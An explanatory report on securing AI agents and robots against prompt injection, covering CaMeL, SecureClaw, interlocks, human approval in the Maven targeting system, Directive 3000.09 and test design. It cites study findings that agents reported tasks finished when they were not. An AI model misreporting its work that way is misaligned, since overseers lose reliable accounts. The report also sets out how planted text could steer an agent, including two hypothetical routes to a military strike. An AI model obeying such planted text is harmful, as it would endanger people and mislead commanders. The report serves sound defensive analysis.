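This approach has serious drawbacks for agents that work from images, because they have to plan for many more situations. On tasks carried out through a computer screen, Foerster and colleagues' version kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Its programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard set of office tasks with planted attacks. A robot in a busy corridor would probably need a plan with even more branches.

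CaMeL's measured benefit depends on the model. In a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced average attack success from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent. Without CaMeL, nearly all the successful attacks were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; only 1.5 per cent of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks were not adaptive, and adaptive ones would probably succeed more often. With a recent model, CaMeL would still firmly limit which steps injected text can add, but it might make little difference to results on a benchmark like this one.

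The remaining 0.2 per cent came from attacks that crossed from one agent to another. Each agent used CaMeL, but the first included text from a web page in its request to the second, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction. The depot would have the same gap if the component that reads the papers sent the gate component a written summary. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack succeeded. For the two strongest models, this reduced the share of maintenance tasks completed by less than one further percentage point.

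### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Any of these checks could fail, so the agent should also have as little access as possible, following the principle of least privilege. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that an agent's permissions never exceed its user's and that developers reduce them further where they can. In their example, a standard file-searching command can also run programs on the files it finds, so the agent should have a tool that only searches. Similarly, the depot's gate account should only be able to open the vehicle gate, and the drone account should not be able to change the drone's flight limits.

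A permanent password lets a hijacked agent act at any time, whereas a credential that expires when the task ends limits the attacker to that period. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system of the same name in which each approval is valid for one use of one exact request:

1. The agent proposes an action, and trusted software adds the identity of the user and session.
2. That software writes the request in a fixed form and computes a fingerprint of it with a secret key.
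3. A policy engine approves or denies that exact fingerprint.
4. A separate program, the executor, recomputes the fingerprint and checks that the approval is recent and unused. Only the executor can carry out the action.

If the agent changes the recipient of a payment after approval, the fingerprint no longer matches and the executor blocks the payment. The same method would stop an agent from using approval for one lorry to open the gate for another.

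Ma and Schmid report that SecureClaw reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 31.5 to 0.6 per cent with GPT-4o-mini, while the number of ordinary tasks completed fell from 68 to 59 out of 97. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that a different enforcement layer, tested on the same benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points in interactive use. Both losses are smaller than CaMeL's average loss of 21.6 points on maintenance tasks, but the comparison is only rough because the tasks and models differed.

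### Hardware interlocks

An interlock is a device that physically prevents a movement unless some condition holds. At the depot, a switch could cut power to the gate motor until a guard turns a key. The switch doesn't process text or run software, so a prompt injection can't affect it.

It would also still work if an attacker took over the agent's computer, as Qu and colleagues did with a humanoid robot. An authorisation gate running on that computer might stop working, so the gate should run on separate hardware that has the only connection to the motor controller.

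Interlocks can usually test only simple conditions. A light beam across the gateway can prevent the gate from closing on a person but can't identify the waiting lorry. The key switch enforces authorisation only if the guard knows which lorry to admit.

### Permissions that are too broad

An authorisation gate enforces whatever the operator signed, even if it was unwise. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message. A mission to "open the gate for deliveries today" would similarly authorise the agent to open it for an attacker's lorry.

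A safer mission would list each expected lorry's registration number, order and arrival time. An attacker could still copy the number plate and papers, so someone would also have to check the lorry or its driver.

Narrow missions take longer to write, and an officer who has to sign dozens in a shift will be tempted to sign a single broad mission instead. The depot could generate narrow missions automatically from its order records, but anyone able to alter those records could then authorise a lorry, so the records would need as much protection as the signing key.

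### Mistakes in the mission

The missing battery condition shows how an authorisation gate can work correctly and still allow the wrong action. An attacker can also cause such a mistake. If the officer pastes a haulier's email into a request, a mission compiler that uses a language model might follow an instruction in the email and add a gate opening to the mission.

The officer's confirmation is the main defence, and it works only if the officer notices the extra line. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend a compact display that highlights permissions with privacy or physical risks. Their 240 trials tested attacks on the planner, not the compiler, so the results don't show how often operators would sign a mistaken mission.

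### False sensor readings

Both gates rely on the state *s*, which software infers from sensors. If the hospital robot's positioning system reports Station 101 when the robot is at Station 103, both gates may approve handing over the package in the wrong place. The provenance rule doesn't prevent this, because the positioning system counts as a trusted sensor.

A condition in the mission can make a sensor reading enough to authorise an action. If a robot is allowed to return to base when its battery is low, an attacker who can fake a low reading can send it home. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest remedies including combining several sensors and setting limits in the low-level controller.

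### Harmful sequences of permitted actions

AuthGuard-R treats a sequence of actions as authorised if each action was authorised when the robot carried it out. At the depot, the agent may be allowed to send the drone to the far side of the site and to open the gate for an expected lorry. If it does both at once, the gate is open and unwatched. A mission can include conditions that prevent particular combinations, but only those that someone has anticipated.

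CaMeL's policies have a similar limit because they examine one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before any tool runs. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests the map against rules in temporal logic. A rule that the depot's gate must always close again after opening would be

AG(gate opened ⇒ AF(gate closed)).

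A means "on every path", G means "always" and F means "eventually". If some path leaves the gate open, the checker returns that path, which the planning model can use to correct the program.

This check covers only the program, so the gate itself might still jam. "Eventually" also sets no deadline, so a program that closes the gate six hours later would pass. Because CaMeLoT simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs. It also needs a complete program in advance, which an agent that replans at every step doesn't have.

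### Genuine changes of plan

If Station 101 really has closed and nobody can reach the operator, AuthGuard-R leaves the medicine undelivered. It rejects ordinary actions whenever it lacks a valid mission or its own software fails. A separate policy can authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help. For a drone, these actions would need to include a safe landing.

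An attacker can exploit this caution with false notices. A false notice may make the robot stop and ask for instructions, though it can't send the robot to Station 103, and enough notices could keep the robot from delivering anything.

The operator can reduce these delays by signing alternatives in advance, for example by authorising delivery to either station. The attacker's notice could then steer the robot to Station 103, because both destinations are in the mission. That may be acceptable for two stations on the same ward, but probably not if one is in another building or the package contains a controlled drug.

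## Human approval and military targeting systems

Human approval stops an injected action only if the person approving it can tell that something is wrong. AuthGuard-R depends on an operator who reads each mission carefully before signing it. US military targeting also depends on human approval, at a much larger scale. When critics raise the risks of AI in targeting, Pentagon officials answer that commanders make every decision.

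### What an approver needs

To catch an injected action, an approver needs five things. At the hypothetical depot, they could look like this:

| The duty officer needs | Approval that would probably fail | Approval that could catch the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | "Delivery ready. Approve?" | "Open the vehicle gate once, for this registration number, before 10:45" |
| Its source | None shown | "Based on papers the driver handed over" |
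| Evidence the agent did not write | The agent's summary of the papers | The order records and the gate camera, on a screen the agent cannot change |
| Time | Forty requests waiting, each with a 15-second limit | A few requests an hour |
| A real option to refuse | A refusal blocks the road and needs a written explanation | The lorry waits in a lay-by while someone phones the supplier |

The approval also has to apply only to that action, which an authorisation gate can enforce. In Yair's second attack on Gemini, a harmless reply counted as approval for an action the user knew nothing about.

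Independent evidence is the hardest of the five to provide. A misled agent may write a misleading summary, and the original documents may be false too, so the officer needs evidence that neither the agent nor the attacker could have written.

A second approver helps less when both officers read the same false summary, because they will tend to make the same mistake. If each officer missed half of all injected requests, and their errors were independent, a quarter of the requests would get past both. With a shared false summary, nearly half might still get past both.

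The system also needs a rule for when nobody answers a request for approval. At a gate, it can safely treat silence as a refusal. An air defence crew with a missile approaching may not have time to approve each shot, so the weapon may have to fire unless someone objects. A person can then only veto the shot, and has to notice a problem within seconds to do so.

### Approval rates for agent permission prompts

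Coding agents provide some of the few measurements of how people respond to approval requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. It cited this as a reason to let a classifier make some of the decisions, because people who approve nearly everything stop paying attention.

The figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably legitimate. Suppose an attacker causes a share *q* of all requests, and people approve legitimate requests at rate *a* and the attacker's at rate *b*. The overall approval rate is

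(1 − q)a + qb.

If the attacker causes one request in 1,000, approving every attack (*b* = 1) instead of catching every attack (*b* = 0) raises the overall approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Security depends on *b*, which is almost impossible to estimate from the 93 per cent figure.

In a study of agent use a month earlier, Anthropic had also found that new users let the agent run without approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and stepping in. That would work less well when an agent controls a gate or a weapon, because the interruption may come too late.

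### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

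These students often didn't use the independent evidence in front of them, so putting the order records on the duty officer's screen may not be enough. The interface might have to make the officer look at them, for example by requiring the officer to enter the order number before it accepts an approval.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran a military version of this kind of experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI system.

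Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make some approvers worse at catching errors, by moving them from distrust to over-reliance. Participants' confidence in themselves, the difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser as highly competent also affected how much they relied on the AI.

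The participants were members of the public rather than trained officers, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Neither experiment included an attacker who chose errors that would look convincing, and such errors would probably be harder to catch.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for targeting. Its prime contractor is the data company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the system in detail in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

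The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. Computer-vision models mark possible targets in satellite and drone images with yellow boxes, which analysts can check.

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user goes from detection to strike in one interface:

1. The user selects a target that the AI has detected.
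2. The software proposes aircraft or other assets for the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
3. The user picks one and orders the strike.
4. The user watches the result through the same system's sensor feeds.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this process used to take eight or nine separate systems.

Language models came later. Maven Threads works with documents that users upload. Maven Agent Studio gives assistants access to an organisation's information and tools, and Maven Logic lets people build language-model functions without writing code. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended what to do next. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies, and automatically distributes what they can release.

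Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a senior official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Many of these users must be new to the system, and Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with only a little knowledge of AI need the most supervision. Stanley said Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during its war with Iran, an average of 342 a day.

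Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the project, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. She also described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. One person's experience doesn't show how often targeters approve targets or how often they are wrong.

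By a rough calculation, such volumes could leave only minutes to review each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people spent 12 hours a day only reviewing targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time at 1,000 targets a day, and just under three minutes at 5,000. Three minutes might be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank, but probably not to read the reports behind the recommendation. Real reviewers may have much longer, because the staffing and the volumes come from different settings and many processed targets never become strikes.

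### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched a system that relies more directly on agents. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The suppliers are Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm whose software coordinates agents. The partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

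The Pentagon says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". If so, a hijacked agent could not launch a strike by itself. The statement does not rule out other actions, such as redirecting a surveillance drone, editing a target's record or sending a message to another unit. The Pentagon also promises rigorous testing but has not said whether the tests include prompt injection.

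People may also be building agents faster than anyone can track them. An intelligence security official outside the programme told the news site Defense One that letting people across the department build their own agents creates many opportunities, but monitoring how each performs is a major challenge. Governing all of them will be nearly impossible, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. Each agent needs its own threat model because it has its own inputs and permissions.

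### Suppliers and other countries

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading commercial model on the Pentagon's classified networks and powered Maven's language tools. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms banning mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which would force contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the label in August.

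The Pentagon has signed up other suppliers for its classified networks. The Jerusalem Post lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run inside Maven. Resistance to prompt injection differs so much between models that a test of Maven with Claude would be weak evidence of its security with another model.

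NATO allies also use Maven. Much less is publicly known about language models in other countries' targeting, but concerns about human approval have already arisen with an older kind of AI. Abraham (2024), writing in +972 Magazine, reported that Israeli intelligence officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender had marked as a militant in Gaza, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The account relies on anonymous officers, and the Israeli military disputes it. If it is accurate, the officers could formally refuse a target but had almost no time or evidence to decide whether they should.

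### Untrusted text on classified networks

A classified network is separate from the public internet, so an outsider can't easily log in and an agent compromised by prompt injection can't easily send secrets out. The separation does much less to keep out an adversary's text, because a targeting system has to process material about the adversary, some of which the adversary wrote.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a plausible use of such a system, in which agents combine intercepted enemy communications, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. An enemy who suspects interception can write messages meant for whoever intercepts them, and anyone can post on social media. Analysts may also upload captured documents. Staff can move all this material onto a classified network through a one-way link, but the link doesn't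 change what the files contain.

Translation or transcription might garble a planted instruction before it reaches the agent. This offers limited protection, since Dorzhiev's simulated robot still obeyed speech that the transcription program had badly garbled.

### Two hypothetical routes to a strike

An attacker could try two ways of using planted text to cause a strike. Both are inferences from public descriptions of these systems, and nobody has reported either being used.

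In one, the text reaches an agent that can act:

1. The adversary puts text in a message, post or document that US intelligence is likely to collect.
2. An agent reads it while it works on something else.
3. The model takes the text as an instruction and makes a tool call.
4. Software carries out the call, and no independent check blocks it.

According to public sources, the agents have tools and Maven's interface can be used to order strikes, but that doesn't mean an agent holds the credential to order one. In the demonstrations a user gives the order, and the Pentagon explicitly denies that Agent Network strikes targets by itself. It is more plausible that a hijacked agent would change a record or redirect a sensor, though public sources don't show which of these actions need approval.

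In the other, the text shapes a recommendation:

1. The adversary's text reaches the agent in the same way.
2. It changes how the agent describes or ranks targets. The agent might treat an unconfirmed report as confirmed, for example, or leave out signs that civilians are nearby.
3. The analyst receives a ranked list with confidence levels and an estimate of civilian harm.
4. The analyst checks the picture, which shows a real building and real vehicles, and passes the target on.
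5. A commander with full authority approves the strike.

Based on the public record, this route is considerably more plausible because it does not require a mistake in the agent's permissions. The system would operate as designed, and the logs would show valid approval at every step.

Armies have always tried to deceive one another with decoys and false radio messages, but prompt injection could add two risks. A false message normally affects only what the reader believes about its subject, while an injected instruction could change how an AI agent treats all its other sources. The analyst might also be unable to see the instruction, whereas a decoy is at least visible to a human reader.

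The attack would be hard because the attacker doesn't know the system's prompts or which of its many feeds the agent will read, and gets little feedback on whether an attempt worked. Other sources may also contradict the planted text. But the attacker can practise on the public version of a commercial model, and each additional feed that might expose false text is also another place to plant it.

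An attacker may find it easier to hide a real target than to create a false one. If planted text makes an agent leave a missile launcher off its list of proposed targets, nobody will be asked to approve or refuse a strike on it. To catch such omissions, commanders would need some way to sample what the agents left out.

No prompt injection against a military system appears to be on the public record. This is only weak evidence that no one has tried, because an attempt could be kept secret or go unrecognised.

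### Officers, officials and analysts

Some current and former officers expect prompt injection attacks on military AI. Liav Caspi, who served in an Israeli military cyberwarfare unit, told Defense News in an article on the Marine Corps Times website that an injected chatbot is "like having a spy in your ranks", able to delete records or bias decisions. He doubts that anyone can fully prevent injection and advises organisations to limit what an assistant can reach. The US Army has bought a tool called Ask Sage, which lets users restrict the data each model can read. Such restrictions help to contain a leak, but a targeting agent needs broad access to do its job, and its most dangerous output is its recommendation.

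Andre Slonopas, a Virginia National Guard member and former army cyber officer, is confident in the army's AI defences but worries about power and water companies. In an exercise in September 2025, an AI attacker defeated a human team that could read all its traffic. The exercise is better evidence about the speed of automated attacks than about injection, but anyone who had to approve actions one by one would also struggle to keep up with that speed.

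Pentagon officials emphasise that people remain in charge. Stanley says Agent Network keeps human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, offers the best argument for their view. He said that before these tools, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software collects the data, people should have more time to judge.

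Manson, Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the opposite is happening. Manson argues that the process has become so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding unnoticed. In their policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that the software shapes the decision before the human sees it, by selecting and ranking the options.

Officials and analysts are partly talking about different things. A commander can have the final say on every strike and still be unable to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The military could have used the time it saved to check targets more carefully or to process more of them. A rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day suggests that it used much of that time to process more, although staff numbers may have risen too.

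CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is the exercise with the 20-person cell, which demonstrates efficiency, but CSIS does not report how many wrong targets the cell approved. The most useful figure would be the share of deliberately false recommendations that reviewers reject at normal working speed, which the Pentagon has not published.

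The consequences could also go beyond a single strike. In a June 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, so that a host country would restrict US bases or flights. An attacker with this aim doesn't need to make the system recommend a particular target, as long as striking the one it recommends would do enough harm to provoke those restrictions.

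### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* one engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and prioritise potential targets.

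The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its other requirements would be relevant to prompt injection:

- Testing must be realistic and include adversaries who adapt.
- A weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
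- Relevant staff must be able to understand and audit its data sources.
- Its AI must be resilient against adversarial attacks and spoofing.
- Operators must have a clear way to switch functions on and off.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development begins and again before they enter service. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

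| System | Covered by the 2023 text? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon that selects and engages targets by itself | Yes | Usually |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base against incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Weapon that engages only targets an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Unarmed drone or vehicle | No | No |
| Software that only recommends targets | Apparently not | No |

The exclusion of unarmed machines would cover the depot's patrol drone and an autonomous cargo version of the Black Hawk helicopter. The helicopter took new missions from a remote operator in mid-flight in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026). Its maker describes the autopilot as deterministic, so it is not an example of a language model in control. But a large helicopter can do serious harm without a weapon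 if someone diverts it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive does not cover decision-support software, and its wording mostly supports them, since it excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Maven is a less clear case because the directive uses the Pentagon dictionary's definition of a weapon system, which includes the equipment a weapon needs to function. An interface that sends the order to strike could arguably be part of such a system. Even then, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous because a person selects each target, so it would have to meet the testing requirements but would not need the senior review.

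The definition also depends on what it means for an operator to select a target. An analyst who accepts the top item on a list has formally selected it, whether they examined it for an hour or a second. The directive sets no minimum review time or standard of evidence. Allied policies are just as general. The Cove, an Australian Army site, quotes Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

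The 2023 text may already have been replaced, or may soon be, so anyone who has to comply with the directive should check for a newer version. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum demands faster adoption of AI and also requires systems to be robust and controllable. It orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard test methods, but does not name prompt injection or decision-support software.

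The 2023 text puts the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in charge of monitoring AI in weapons. According to Soldier Systems, that office, which also supports Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

Congress may go further than the directive. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee added the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its draft of the annual defence bill, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains. The bill would also bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without such judgement. Decision-support software is used for planning, so this would close much of the gap. But the bill doesn't specify what the judgement must involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A targeter who clicks "accept" without knowing why the software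 flagged a target might still meet the requirement.

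## Testing the whole system and deciding whether to connect it

As with Maven, the rate at which people reject false requests is a key measure at the hypothetical depot, and engineers can measure it before they let the agent operate the gate. They need to test the model, the gate controller and the officer who approves requests together, because each can pass a separate test and the combined system can still let in the wrong lorry.

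### A test plan for the depot

The threat model lists seven inputs and two effectors, which makes fourteen combinations to attack. For each, the testers plant text in the input and try to make the effector do something nobody authorised. They also try to keep the gate shut and to get a false report to the officer, since neither requires a gate command. Some tests must run for several days because text in the agent's shift notes can take effect long after it arrives.

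The testers should know the system prompt, the tools and the rules of every check, and should revise their attacks after each failure, because a fixed list can miss attacks that would work. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of ten fixed attacks that misrepresented where an instruction came from, but followed two of ten once another model could revise them. The fixed attacks worked better overall against Qwen2.5 7B, so a test plan needs both fixed and revised attacks.

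In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents that had email, files and a command line. They found at least ten significant security breaches. The team had not followed the agent software's security advice, so the breaches are weak evidence about a carefully configured system. Several agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise, which matters for any test. The depot's testers should therefore take their results from the gate's position sensor and the server's log, never from the agent's report.

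Most attacks belong in simulation, where a mistake hurts nobody and a trial takes seconds. CISA's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, recommends starting with simple test systems, then moving to realistic ones that include real hardware, and only then testing in production. At the depot, the stages could be:

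| Stage | What it is good for |
|---|---|
| Simulated gate and drone, real model and checks | Thousands of attack texts on every input |
| Real gate controller, scanner and camera, with the motor disconnected | OCR errors, delays, and commands that reach the controller without passing the checks |
| Whole system on a closed site | Emergency stops, drone landings, signs at real distances |
| Live deliveries, with the agent recommending and a guard operating the gate | False alarms, and how carefully officers read requests |

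The last stage should include planted false requests, so that the depot learns how many its officers catch at normal working speed.

A new model, prompt or tool can change any of these results, so the testers have to repeat the attacks after each change. The depot's contract with its model supplier should rule out unannounced updates.

### Scoring safety, authorisation and useful work

Every trial needs three scores, because each can hide a failure in the others:

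| What happens | Physically safe? | Authorised? | Useful work done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate opens for the expected lorry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gate opens smoothly for the attacker's lorry | Yes | No | No |
| Gate closes on the expected lorry | No | Yes | No |
| Gate never moves | Yes | Yes | No |

A gate with a broken motor would score perfectly on safety and authorisation, and so would a robot that refuses every order or freezes whenever it reads a warning. An attacker may want the system to stop working, so the testers should count unnecessary stops as failures.

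Chepuri and Srivastava also wrote eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. A safety gate on its own let all eleven through and blocked no legitimate work, so it would have passed a test that didn't score authorisation.

They combine security and usefulness in one number. If *U* is the share of attacks that end in an unauthorised action, and *B* is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes, the score is

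2(1 − U)B / ((1 − U) + B).

A robot that never moves has *U* = 0 and *B* = 0, and scores 0. The combined score therefore solves the problem of the broken motor, but it is too lenient for a dangerous machine. A system that lets through 5 per cent of attacks and completes 95 per cent of its tasks scores 0.95. That sounds excellent for a shopping assistant, but letting through 5 per cent of attacks would be terrible at an ammunition store. It's safer to set a separate limit for each measure and reject a system that fails any of them.

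Chepuri and Srivastava recommend measuring how long the gate takes to make a decision, both on average and in the slowest 1 per cent of cases, because a rare long pause can disrupt a moving robot. They also recommend repeating the measurement while an attacker floods the gate with requests it has to reject.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

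1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who could add a line to one delivery note every working day would make 200 attempts in about nine months. To keep the chance of any success over those attempts below 1 per cent, the depot would need to hold the attacker's success rate to about 1 in 20,000 per attempt.

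Real attempts are not independent. Suppose one attack text in 200 always works on the depot's agent and the others never do, so the average success rate is again 0.5 per cent. An attacker who picks one text at random and repeats it 200 times has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with about 63 per cent for an attacker who tries 200 different texts. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the system will find the working text beforehand and succeed on the first real attempt.

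The formula can be far off, as Anthropic's coding test of Claude Fable 5.1 shows. With safeguards on, the older of the test's two attackers succeeded in 2.05 per cent of attempts. If the attempts had been independent, 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios should have broken about 39, but the attacker broke only 18 because its successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios.

Defenders also respond. A guard who notices one strange delivery note will read the next ones more carefully, which lowers the attacker's chances. The formula is most useful for checking whether a small percentage is really small. Testers should report both the average success rate and the number of scenarios the attack succeeded in at least once.

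### What a clean result proves

A test with no failures still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean run of *n* independent trials would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 7 (legitimate actions that AuthGuard-R accepted) | 35% |
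| 20 (harmless commands that RIPA's filter passed) | 14% |
| 109 (unauthorised actions that AuthGuard-R blocked) | 2.7% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| About 60,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000 |

A filter that raises no false alarms in 20 trials could still have a false alarm rate of 14 per cent. At that rate, if the depot's agent reads 300 documents a day, the filter would hold up about 42 of them.

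The bottom row is the depot's target from the previous calculation. Simulation could provide 60,000 trials, but driving a real lorry up to a gate that many times is impractical, so the depot can't establish such a low rate by testing the physical system alone.

Dorzhiev recommends at least 100 runs for a stable estimate and criticises earlier robot studies that used five. That is good advice for a model whose answers vary. But if a model gives nearly the same answer every time, running one text 100 times reveals almost nothing about how the model will respond to another, and testing 100 different texts would be a better use of the same effort.

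The limits also assume that the trials resemble what the system will face. Attackers look for cases that nobody tested, so the 2.7 per cent limit applies only to attacks like the 109 tested, and a determined opponent could succeed more often.

### Why the gate needs code review or proof

Percentage failure rates are particularly misleading for an authorisation gate made of ordinary software. A model may resist an attack on one attempt and follow it on the next, but a fixed program treats the same input the same way each time. If the gate wrongly accepts registration numbers with a trailing space, an attacker who knows about the bug would succeed every time, even if the gate failed on only one in a million randomly sampled requests.

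For that reason someone has to read the code, or prove mathematically that it accepts only what the mission allows. AuthGuard-R's core is about 1,800 lines of Python, which a careful reviewer could read in a few days, whereas no one can review a language model that way. A reviewer should start with the parts that Chepuri and Srivastava's proofs assume to be correct, such as the normaliser.

In AuthGuard-R's early test, the mission lacked a battery condition. Neither reviewing the code nor proving it correct would have caught the omission, because the code correctly enforced the mission as written. So someone who knows the depot's work has to read the missions as well. The testers should also crash the gate software on purpose and check that the motor then ignores the agent.

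### Official guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published their principles for operational technology, the computers and controllers that run industrial equipment. The agencies' definition includes physical access control, so it covers the depot's gate.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They place such models mainly in business networks, working on data the plant sends out, and prefer connections that give the AI system no permanent access to the plant. They would limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and they warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can grow before the operators notice. Operators should set thresholds at which a process goes back to conventional automation or manual control.

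In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested information on how to measure and improve the security of AI agents (NIST, 2026). The request sets no rules for anyone who has to decide about a gate now. Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI* reports that the questions included how to constrain an agent's access, and that the replies, due by 9 March, would feed into future guidelines. Shapira and colleagues mention a separate NIST initiative on agent standards, announced in February, which prioritises identity, authorisation and security.

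In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies issued guidance on agents that is stricter than the December principles. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Until evaluation methods mature, organisations should put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency and assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, according to a passage quoted by the AI firm TinyFish.

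The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the newest of these documents, a statement on agents in cyber defence, on 24 July. It suggests live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt an agent. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*, organisations should also isolate their agents and increase autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

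| Document | Human control | Fallback | Limits on active control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for operational technology, December 2025 | Operators take part in critical decisions | Conventional automation or manual control | Limited without a human; no safety decisions by language models |
| NIST request, January 2026 | No rule | No rule | Asks how to constrain access |
| Guidance on agents, May 2026 | Designers or operators decide which actions need approval | Reversibility and containment before efficiency | Low-risk tasks only; no broad access to critical systems |
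| Australian statement, July 2026 | Live monitoring and alerts | A way to halt the agent | More autonomy only with more assurance |

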